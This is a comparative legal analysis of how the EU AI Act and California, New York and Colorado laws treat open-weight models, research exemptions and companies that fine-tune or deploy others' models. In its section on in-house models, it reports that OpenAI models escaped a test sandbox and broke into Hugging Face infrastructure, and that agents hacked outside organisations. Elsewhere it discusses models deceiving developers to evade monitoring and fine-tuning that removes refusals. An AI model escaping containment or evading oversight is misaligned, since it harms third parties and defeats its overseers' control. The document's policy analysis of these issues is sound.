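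A provider decides for itself whether it meets the conditions. The guidelines are not final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* says. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, has begun to check compliance. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers.

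### What the downstream company has to work out for itself

The software company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it to rank job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system. It will have to document the tool, manage its risks and show that it is accurate. The Act does not reduce these duties for companies that build on an open model.

If the company had licensed a closed model, the provider would have had to give it documentation on the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, how to integrate it, the type and origin of its training and testing data, and how that data was selected. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to supply this information within 14 days of a request. The publisher of a qualifying open model has no obligations to the company beyond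 those it has to the public.

The company can reconstruct some of the missing information. It can count the model's parameters, study its architecture and run as many tests as it likes, such as submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. In some ways it is better placed than the customer of a closed provider, because it can examine the model's internal workings and keep a copy that nobody else can change.

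The company cannot recover the model's history from the weights. The public summary describes the training content in general terms, but does not let the company check individual documents or find out which tests the model failed during development. If the tool marks down applicants from certain schools, the company can measure the effect and may be able to correct it with more fine-tuning, but probably cannot trace the problem to its source. It also cannot be sure that a good score on a public test reflects real ability, because the test questions may have been in the training data.

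So neither the software company nor anyone else has to document the model, and the company has to meet its own duties without that documentation.

A possible remedy is in the European Commission's *Article 25*, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The words "AI model" were added to this rule by the July 2026 amendments and do not appear in the earlier text reproduced by activeMind.legal. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 89*, part of the Act's preamble, makes the same distinction.

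On this wording, the publisher of an open general-purpose model still has to reach an agreement with the hiring company, even though Article 53(2) exempts it from the general duty to supply documentation. This seems hard to apply to a model with thousands of downloads, because the publisher may not know who has built what with it. The article does not specify whether standard terms on the download page would be enough. If the company builds a product that is not high-risk, such as a writing assistant, it has no claim under this rule.

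### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat open and closed models alike. Posting a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report. A large frontier developer also needs a safety framework, whether it sells access to the model or gives the weights away.

Publishing a model's weights changes what some of these duties involve. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer protects its unreleased weights, but this requirement no longer matters for a model that anyone can download. The developer must still report critical safety incidents, but it may learn of one only from the news, because other people run copies of the model on their own machines.

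The American laws still require less from publishers of most open models than EU law does. A model trained with 10^24 operations is far below the American threshold of 10^26, so its publisher has no duties under either act. In the EU, the same publisher needs a copyright policy and a training summary even if it qualifies for the exemption. At 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU presumes systemic risk and applies its strictest model duties, while California and New York still require nothing.

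SB 1047 dealt with open weights more directly. It required developers to be able to shut a model down, and early critics objected that developers couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. The version that reached Newsom limited the duty to training and to copies the developer controlled, so an open-weight developer would not have had to be able to shut down copies that other people ran.

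This removed a duty that no open-weight developer could have carried out, but it left another that worried them, which was to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from versions of their models that others had modestly fine-tuned. De Gregorio argues that broad standards of this kind favour closed models, because the publisher of an open model cannot see or control what people do with it.

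### The argument over responsibility

Supporters of an exemption say that openness spreads knowledge and makes the market more competitive. Outside researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission, and a small company can build on one without paying to train its own. According to Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024), some participants in the AI Act negotiations warned that regulating open models without an exemption would stifle innovation, while others worried about security if anyone could obtain the models.

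Both sides agree that a publisher cannot monitor or recall copies of its weights. De Gregorio lists the safeguards that stop working after release: limits on how many requests a person can make, monitoring for misuse, and watermarks, which users can often remove. People can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Supporters conclude that it is unfair to hold publishers responsible for what others do, while critics conclude that publishers should do more before release because they can do so little afterwards.

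The critics have the better argument about duties that a developer can carry out before release. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, record the results and decide whether to post the weights, even if it can't monitor copies later. That inability is a good reason only to spare it duties such as continuous monitoring or a universal off-switch. SB 1047 followed this distinction by limiting its shutdown duty. Article 53(2) doesn't, because it waives documentation, which the developer is best placed to write. That waiver has to be justified by the cost of compliance, particularly to volunteers and small groups, and by the modest risk from models below the systemic-risk level.

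It is also doubtful that anyone downstream could take over the publisher's responsibilities. A company that builds a product on the model can test the product, but it has no reason to find out whether the model could help someone design a weapon. Many users have no duties under the Act because it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who downloads a model to commit fraud is breaking the criminal law, but the criminal law gives regulators nothing to inspect beforehand.

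De Gregorio proposes controlling particular capabilities instead of whole models. If tests showed that a model could reliably write attacks on critical software, its developer might have to keep that capability behind access checks while releasing the rest. He concedes that this would be technically difficult. The approach would at least tie the restriction to evidence of what the model can do, which neither a licence nor a compute threshold does.

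### How far open models trail closed ones

A common defence of lighter rules is that open models are weaker than the best closed ones and so pose less risk. Researchers usually measure this gap in capability by how many months ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now.

The gap between the best open-weight and closed models was small in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

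The gap may be slightly longer in cybersecurity, where misuse is an obvious concern. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The measured gap between open models and the frontier depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to the public tests. If so, estimates that rely on public tests understate the gap.

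Even the longer estimates only weakly support the claim about risk. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous hacking ability in January, and its developer lets only vetted security firms use it. If open-weight models are six months behind, anyone can download a model with the same ability in July, and no one can then restrict it. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, but attackers still get the ability.

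The value of that time depends on how quickly defenders can act. In October, a report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page said that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Safeguards differ as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the hazardous tasks SaferAI set. A slightly weaker model that always helps may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that often refuses.

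In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer keep strong hacking abilities from malicious users. That weakens the case for restricting any single model, since attackers can download another, but the next model could still add to what they already have.

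These measurements concern the leading open models. The claim of lower risk is much more plausible for the many smaller ones, and the EU's exemption mostly covers those. The boundary is imperfect because it depends largely on training compute. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 used 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The EU would therefore not presume that Kimi K2 posed systemic risk, although it was one of the strongest open models of its time. The Commission can individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but until it does, a provider that meets the licence conditions can use the exemption.

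### Who has sought an exemption

In July 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, six organisations issued a joint paper asking for lighter treatment of open-source development. Two of them, GitHub and Hugging Face, are companies that host open-source code and models, and their business depends on people sharing them. The others were Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future. The six asked lawmakers to make clear that posting components in a public repository would not by itself bring developers under the Act, and to set proportionate rules for large models.

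European industrial policy was also a factor. Lawmakers worried about the effect on open source because many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open Source AI* (2024). The best known was Mistral, a French company that lobbied for lighter rules on large models.

OpenAI reportedly wants any US federal safety rules to apply only to the leading laboratories and to exclude start-ups and open-weight models. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026), which reports this, is weak evidence of the company's exact position because it appears to be machine-written and quotes no OpenAI document on this point. It describes the proposal as a way to protect large companies from competition, which is an odd reading because the exclusion would spare smaller rivals the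 cost of compliance. However, the exclusion would also relieve OpenAI of duties for any open-weight models of its own.

An exclusion for all open-weight models would be much broader than the EU's, which doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If it were combined with a ban on state AI laws, a large American developer could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and release the weights without the safety framework or risk summaries that SB 53 now requires.

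## Exemptions for research and universities

A researcher can avoid some of the AI Act's duties by using an open licence. Legislatures have also exempted research itself, based on the purpose of the work, the stage it has reached or the institution that does it.

| Provision | What it exempts | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(6) | Systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | Use for another purpose |
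| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service | Release, first use for the intended purpose, or testing in real-world conditions |
| RAISE Act, colleges | Accredited colleges and universities in New York, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models | Work that is not academic research |
| RAISE Act, Empire AI | A consortium of New York research institutions that share a computing centre | Nothing in the act |

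### Purpose and stage in the EU

According to Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, Article 2(6) exempts finished systems that meet two conditions. The developer must have made the system solely for scientific research, and whoever puts it into service must also do so solely for research. A university meets both conditions if it builds a program to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory. If it instead buys a company's diagnostic tool for the same research, the first condition isn't met, because the company made the tool for patients. According to Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, the exemption likewise doesn't cover other systems just because they are useful for research.

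It is unclear whether the exemption applies when a project's purpose changes. A hospital team might start building a skin-cancer detector for patients, then decide to finish it purely as a research instrument. The Act does not specify whether research must be the sole purpose throughout the project, so Meszaros and colleagues leave open whether the exemption covers the detector.

Article 2(8) exempts unfinished work, including commercial work. A company can develop a hiring tool for years without any duties under the Act, as long as it doesn't sell the tool, use it to hire anyone or test it in real-world conditions. Real-world testing means a temporary trial of the system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. For high-risk systems, such testing requires participants' consent and official approval, among other things. Meszaros and colleagues describe a device that records conversations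 in a hospital room and sends them to the developer's laboratory, where a model makes predictions that no doctor sees. If the model is meant for diagnosis, the setup may count as real-world testing.

Neither exemption transfers the duties to anyone else. Under Article 2(8), the developer takes them on at release. Under Article 2(6), nobody has them while the system stays in research, though data protection law and the rules on medical research still apply.

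The Act does not define scientific research. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no other EU law defines it in its binding provisions either. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a definition for the EU's data protection regulation, and Wyber expects other laws to use that definition if it passes.

### Colleges in New York

The RAISE Act exempts institutions, but the text from the New York State Senate limits the exemption for colleges in two ways. The college must be in New York, so a Boston university that offered a frontier model in New York would have the usual duties. The college is also exempt only "to the extent" that it is doing academic research, so it would probably lose the exemption for a model it sold to businesses. The exemption for Empire AI covers the consortium whatever it does. A company that trained a model on the consortium's computers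 would probably still count as a developer, since the exemption names only the consortium.

Few universities can afford a training run of more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption matters little at present. It would matter a great deal to a university that did one, because large universities often take in more than $500 million a year from fees, hospitals and grants, and the revenue test could put them in the same tier as Google. SB 53 has no exemption for universities, so Stanford would probably be a large frontier developer under that law if it trained such a model.

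If an exempt New York college posted the weights of a frontier model, it would not have to publish a transparency report or tell the state about accidents. The companies that downloaded the model would have no duties either, unless they were frontier developers themselves. This assumes that posting the weights is part of academic research, which the act does not settle.

### Definitions that make room for research

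The California bills protected research mainly through their definitions and triggers. SB 1047 required an assessment of catastrophic harm before any use of a model, except use exclusively for training it, for reasonable evaluation of it or for complying with the law. Before training, a laboratory would still have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. It could then have trained and tested the model without the assessment, but would have needed the assessment before using the model to work on the laboratory's own software.

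In the AGORA text of SB 53, the definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access to a model primarily to develop or evaluate it. A laboratory can therefore send an unreleased model to a university group for safety tests without first publishing a transparency report. "Primarily" is looser than SB 1047's "exclusively", so the group could also make some other use of the model. The RAISE Act has the same definition as SB 53.

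Under both acts, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also be a critical safety incident, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Without this exception, a laboratory testing for deception might have to report an incident whenever its tests elicited it.

None of these definitions exempts a large developer's internal use. The developer must explain in its framework how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how it deals with models that get around oversight. Frontier developers of every size must also report critical safety incidents that happen inside the company, and all these duties apply even if the developer calls the work research.

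### A model published with a paper

Suppose a university researcher studying bias trains a model to rank job applications. She posts the weights, the code and a working demonstration online with her conference paper. A staffing company then downloads the model and uses it on real applicants.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems put into service for research, but it does not mention placing them on the market. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that researchers who are exempt while they work in the laboratory can therefore lose the exemption by publishing in the ordinary way. A developer can place a system on the market without charging for it, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission lists public repositories among the places where a general-purpose model can be placed on the market. Major machine-learning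 conferences encourage authors to publish their models and code, so many researchers could be affected.

Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the researcher could be the provider of a high-risk system. Her duties would last for the system's life, probably long after her grant ran out.

Supplying a system counts as making it available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", so the argument depends on what "commercial activity" means. Under the Commission's guide to EU product law, the test is how regularly someone supplies products and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists do not count. Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading that includes professional work at a university. They fear that a narrow reading would let public bodies escape the Act, although governments use many of the systems it treats as high-risk.

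That fear seems exaggerated. A public agency that uses its own system puts it into service, which brings the agency under the Act even without commercial activity. So a court could treat a single academic upload as non-commercial and still hold government agencies to their duties.

The narrow reading does have a different cost. If the researcher never placed the tool on the market, she is not its provider. A staffing company that runs it unchanged may be only a deployer, which would leave nobody with the provider's duties. On the broad reading, responsibility depends on what she said the tool was for and what the company did to it:

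| What happens | Who is the provider |
|---|---|
| The researcher uses the tool only in her laboratory | Nobody with duties under the Act |
| She posts it as a tool for ranking applicants | The researcher, from the upload |
| The company uses that tool unchanged | Still the researcher; the company is a deployer |
| The company substantially modifies that tool | The company, from the modification |
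| She posts it for research only, and the company uses it for hiring | The company, from the change of purpose |

Wernick and Meding suggest that a researcher can reduce her legal exposure by stating clearly that her tool is for research. She can also post only the weights, because the high-risk duties apply to systems and a bare model may not be one. They doubt that either step gives much legal certainty, partly because providers must anticipate foreseeable misuse. If she releases a general-purpose model under a research-only licence, she also loses the open-source exemption.

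They admit that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first. They worry mainly that cautious university lawyers will stop researchers from publishing. They cite the difficulties that EU data protection law caused for medical research, which makes the worry reasonable but does not show that the AI Act has had this effect. They want the Commission to state when publication triggers the Act, and to give research institutions the same relief as small firms. According to the Commission's Interoperable Europe portal, others have also asked for more detail on the research exemptions, and the Commission planned a range of guidance on high-risk systems for 2026.

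### Commercial work under a research label

Critics of industry worry that companies will stretch the exemptions, while academics worry that they are too narrow. Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, raised the first concern in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), which announces a seminar on her paper, she argues that the proposed exemption did not account for how research now involves many disciplines and a mixture of public and private bodies. In her title, she asks whether the exemption could be a means of regulatory arbitrage, which here means arranging or describing work so that lighter rules apply.

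A university may call a diagnostic tool project science while the company developing it with them plans to sell the result. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders require such partnerships, and that the people involved may honestly not know whether their work will become a product. They also imagine a company that splits a diagnostic platform into three systems, gets approval to test one in a hospital, and keeps the other two officially "in the lab", where they use the hospital's data. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) would class this as "avoision", conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and evasion.

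The usual reply is that once the company sells the diagnostic tool, or a doctor relies on it to treat a patient, neither research exemption applies and the company has all the provider's duties. Meszaros and colleagues also doubt that schemes like the split platform would succeed, because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU.

The reply is convincing for diagnostic and hiring tools. Such tools do most of their harm when someone uses them to make decisions about real people, and by then the exemption has ended, so calling the project research only delays the duties.

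### Powerful models that stay in-house

The reply is much weaker for models that can do harm before release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. That model had not been released on the market, so no release had restored any duties.

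Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers much internal use despite its research exemptions, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". On this view, the exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company starts using a system internally. Only Article 2(6), which requires research to be the system's sole purpose, can still exempt it. A company that uses one system for research, legal work and customer support cannot meet that requirement.

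The remaining use, and the one that worries Pistillo most, is a model that helps to design and train its successors. A company could say that it uses such a model only for research and development. The Act does not define "scientific", so it is unclear whether this research qualifies. The words "in the Union" cause another difficulty, because a laboratory might run the model only in California.

The Act's preamble does not resolve the matter. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the recital also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. Providers must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This duty helps with a model the company eventually sells in Europe, but less clearly with one it never intends to sell there.

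*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say they think the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

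SB 53 and the RAISE Act are clearer, since both explicitly mention internal use. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that neither law defines "extensively", so a developer largely decides when it must review internal use under its framework. The states receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test results, and neither law provides for independent checks. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often remove safeguards from the models they use internally and let those models change code or start training runs, so the internal version may be riskier than the one on sale.

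Under the incident rules, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage is generally not a critical safety incident in either state. It can count as one if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore go unreported under both laws.

### Researchers without an institution

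Neither EU exemption depends on the institution, so an independent researcher can use them as easily as a university can. They help less if she wants to examine someone else's commercial product, because its maker did not develop it solely for research. Banned systems are especially hard to study because the Act prohibits using them as well as selling them. Wernick and Meding see very little room for studying one that another company built, even to show what is wrong with it.

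New York's exemption depends on the type of institution. A non-profit safety laboratory that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have a frontier developer's duties, while a college doing the same experiment would have none. But independent researchers almost never train models of that size, so being excluded from the exemption makes no difference to most of them.

AI safety bills may burden security researchers less directly. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by disclose.io, which campaigns for better treatment of people who report security flaws, found that none of the bills puts duties on researchers or gives them a safe harbour, a clause that protects good-faith testing. Suppose a hospital hires a freelance tester to look for weaknesses in its network, and she asks a frontier model for help. The model's developer has to plan for cyberattacks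 and often can't tell her request from a criminal's, so its safest course is to have the model refuse.

In draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST suggests giving "verified organizations" earlier access to a model's ability to find security flaws. A university department would probably pass verification more easily than a freelancer. The New York exemption would not help either get early access, because it relieves colleges of developers' duties but does not give anyone a right to use a model.

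The review acknowledges a weakness in its argument, since developers refused such requests before these laws existed. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models blocked requests from its staff, who then used an open-weight model on their own machines. The new laws may give developers another reason to keep strict filters, but there is no direct evidence yet that the laws have made the filters stricter.

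Connecticut's 2026 act protects the activity more directly by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed. The freelancer's work for the hospital falls outside that definition, whether or not she belongs to an institution. A developer may still refuse her request, so the review proposes adding a clause stating that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith testing of systems the user has permission to test.

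## Companies that modify or deploy someone else's model

Far more companies use AI than train it. An employer may buy a finished hiring tool, or a software firm may download a model and fine-tune it. Lawmakers have to decide whether such a company is merely using someone else's product or has become responsible for a new one. The EU AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53 and Colorado's two acts each set different rules for this.

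### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system in three situations.

The simplest way for a company to become the provider is to put its own name on the product. A recruitment agency that sells another firm's ranking tool under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it has not changed the software. The two firms can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

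A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that is already on the market and the system remains high-risk. A change is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. An employer that retrains a hiring tool on its own past hires may well make such a change, because the tool's error rates for men and women could shift. A vendor that expects customers to retrain the tool can test how retraining affects it and write the permitted limits into its assessment. Customers who stay within those limits remain deployers.

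The last trigger is a change of purpose that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. An employer can make this change without altering any software, by having a general chatbot rank job applicants. The employer then becomes the provider, unless the chatbot's maker failed to exclude high-risk uses. In that case, under the Commission's draft guidance, the maker was already the provider of a high-risk system.

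From December 2027, the new provider of a hiring tool will have to manage its risks, document it, check before use that it meets the Act's requirements, monitor it and report serious incidents. An employer that runs the tool as supplied has far fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to a competent person, watch for problems and keep the logs.

The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still give the new provider the information, technical access and other help it reasonably needs. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in a chatbot's terms of use can therefore make the employer the provider and excuse the maker from handing over documentation. The employer can then seek that help only through the written agreement that Article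 25 separately requires from suppliers of models.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as went into the original.

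Suppose a laboratory trained a base model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider at a third of that, or 10^25. A company that fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations, about 3% of the original, therefore has no duties as a model provider, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25, or 40%, does. The new model is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold because the base model already was. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and takes on all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, including documentation, a copyright policy, a training summary, risk evaluation and incident reports.

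The documentation and the training summary need to cover only what the modifier added. The laboratory keeps its duties for the original model.

Many modifiers will not know how much compute the original model took, because closed laboratories rarely publish the figure. If a modifier cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. For the example model, a company that can neither find nor estimate the figure therefore reaches the cutoff at a third of the compute that a company that knows it could use.

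The rule exempts nearly all modifiers. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^25 operations cost $10 million, and the Commission acknowledged when it wrote the guidelines that few modifications were large enough to count. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the one-third threshold, and the result may be much more useful to a criminal than the original. Since the criterion is only indicative, the AI Office could still treat such a modifier as a provider, though the modifier would find this hard to predict.

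Small changes can also accumulate. If four companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the version they received, the last version has taken nearly three times the compute of the first, even though no company added more than a third to the version it started from.

### SB 1047 and the cheap fine-tune

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set a lower threshold for fine-tuning than for training. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model. It would then have needed its own safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and an annual audit, as if it had trained the model from scratch.

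Below that line, the bill treated a modified model as a "covered model derivative". The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

When Senator Wiener announced the $10 million threshold in August 2024, he said that anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations under the bill, and that this would spare the great majority of people working with open models. The final text did spare them, but its definition of a derivative seems to relieve the original developer as well. The definition includes unmodified copies, copies altered in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. It includes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10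 million, so under a literal reading a cheaper fine-tune is not a derivative.

| Fine-tuning compute | Cost at one dollar per 10^18 operations | Literal status | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | $1,000 | Neither a covered model nor a derivative | Nobody, under this definition |
| 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | Derivative | The original developer |
| 4 × 10^25 | $40 million | New covered model | The fine-tuner |

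This looks like a drafting mistake, in which someone copied the cost clause from the definition of a covered model and forgot to reverse it. It would have been strange to hold a laboratory responsible for a $20 million modification, which few companies could afford, but not for a $1,000 one that any competent programmer could make.

Other parts of the bill would have closed some of the gap. The developer's protocol would have had to describe how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, regardless of cost. A court might also have decided that a fine-tuned copy inside an app was a copy "combined with other software", or that the original model had materially enabled the harm. Because the bill was vetoed, no court will rule on either question.

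The bill also prevented developers from passing their liability on to customers. The California Legislature voided any contract term that required a business using a developer's model to reimburse the developer for penalties under the act, whether the parties had negotiated the term or the customer had clicked to accept it. Without this clause, a hospital could have had to pay for a developer's failure to test its model, even though the hospital had no say in the testing. Developers could still have raised their prices, restricted what customers did with the model or turned some customers away.

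### Inherited compute under SB 53

SB 53 has no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning, so it is unclear how the law treats someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model. An example is a start-up that downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^21.

In AGORA's copy of the act, the count of operations for a frontier model includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A "preceding" model could be one that somebody else trained. On that reading, the count for the start-up's version includes all 2 × 10^26 operations from the original model, so it is a frontier model from the first day.

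The start-up still probably isn't a frontier developer. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and specifies that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The start-up has used 10^21 operations, far below that threshold. Counting the laboratory's compute toward the start-up's total would also require a transparency report from every hobbyist who released a modified version. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

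Under the better reading, a model can take more than 10^26 operations to train without anyone having to publish a transparency report or tell the state about a critical safety incident. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^25 more, the finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26. It is a frontier model if the two runs count together, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, the second company would be the provider of a systemic-risk model.

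It is also unclear what the original developer owes once customers have changed its model. The developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version itself, but not for a customer's version. It must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but the act does not settle whether these include a version that a customer has retrained and runs on its own machines.

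The three laws treat the same work quite differently. The table assumes a base model of 2 × 10^26 operations, a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations and the narrower reading of SB 53.

| Compute the modifier adds | EU guidelines | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | No model duties | No duties | No duties |
| 4 × 10^25 | No model duties | Full developer duties | No duties |
| 8 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk provider | Full developer duties | No duties |
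| 1.2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk provider | Full developer duties | Frontier developer |

### Colorado's original division of labour

Colorado's laws cover AI tools based on how they affect people, regardless of compute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups.

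The law also divided duties by what each party was likely to know. The developer had to tell deployers what kind of data it had used to train the system, how it had tested for accuracy and discrimination, what the known or reasonably foreseeable limitations were, and how to monitor the system in use. The deployer had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year and after any substantial modification, and check annually that the system was not discriminating. It also had to notify the people affected before a decision and, after a rejection, give them the main reasons and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. Either party had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

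A company that modified someone else's system counted as a developer if its change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. This test addresses the danger more directly than a count of computing operations does. A firm that fine-tuned a hiring tool on old hiring records, which often reflect past prejudice, could easily have met the test even if it used little computing.

### The exemption for small deployers

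Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees did not need the risk-management programme, the impact assessments, the annual checks or a public statement about their systems. They had to meet several conditions for as long as they used the system:

- they did not train the system on their own data;
- they used it only for purposes the developer had disclosed;
- the system continued learning from data other than their own;
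- they gave consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had completed and passed on.

The third condition is oddly worded. Many tools do not keep learning after sale, and read literally, the condition would have denied the exemption to small firms using them. The drafters presumably meant that any further learning had to come from other people's data.

A letting agency with 30 staff that bought a tool for screening tenants would have been exempt from having to carry out an impact assessment and run a risk programme. It would still have had to take reasonable care, notify applicants, explain rejections and hear appeals. If it then trained the tool on its own records of late payments, it would have lost the exemption and might also have become a developer. It would also have lost the exemption, but not become a developer, on the day it took on its fiftieth full-time worker.

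The conditions were sensible because they removed the exemption when a small firm did something the developer could not have tested. But the last condition did not ensure that anyone assessed the tool. The developer had to supply the information a deployer needed for an impact assessment, but didn't have to complete one itself. If it didn't, the letting agency had nothing to pass on and remained exempt. Headcount was also a weak guide to the number of people at risk, since an online lender with 40 staff can turn down tens of thousands of applicants a year.

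The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) would have widened the exemption by changing its employee threshold, among many other amendments, but attempts to amend the act that year failed. Because the act never took effect, there is no record of how many firms would have used the exemption or how developers would have responded.

### What the 2026 act removed, kept and moved

Colorado's 2026 replacement act has no exemption for small deployers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts it with California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which exempt businesses below certain levels of revenue and data use. Colorado's act also covers non-profits, although regulated industries get some relief.

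That sounds tougher on small firms, but the duties from which they used to be exempt no longer bind anyone.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2024 act, exempt small deployer | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developer and deployer | Yes | Nobody |
| Risk-management programme | Deployer | No | Nobody |
| Impact assessment and annual check | Deployer | No | Nobody |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Developer and deployer | Yes | Nobody |
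| Documentation for deployers | Developer | Not applicable | Developer, in shorter form |
| Notice of material updates | No separate duty | Not applicable | Developer |
| Notice before a decision | Deployer | Yes | Deployer of any size |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Deployer | Yes | Deployer of any size, within 30 days |
| Correction of data and human review | Deployer | Yes | Deployer of any size, with limits |

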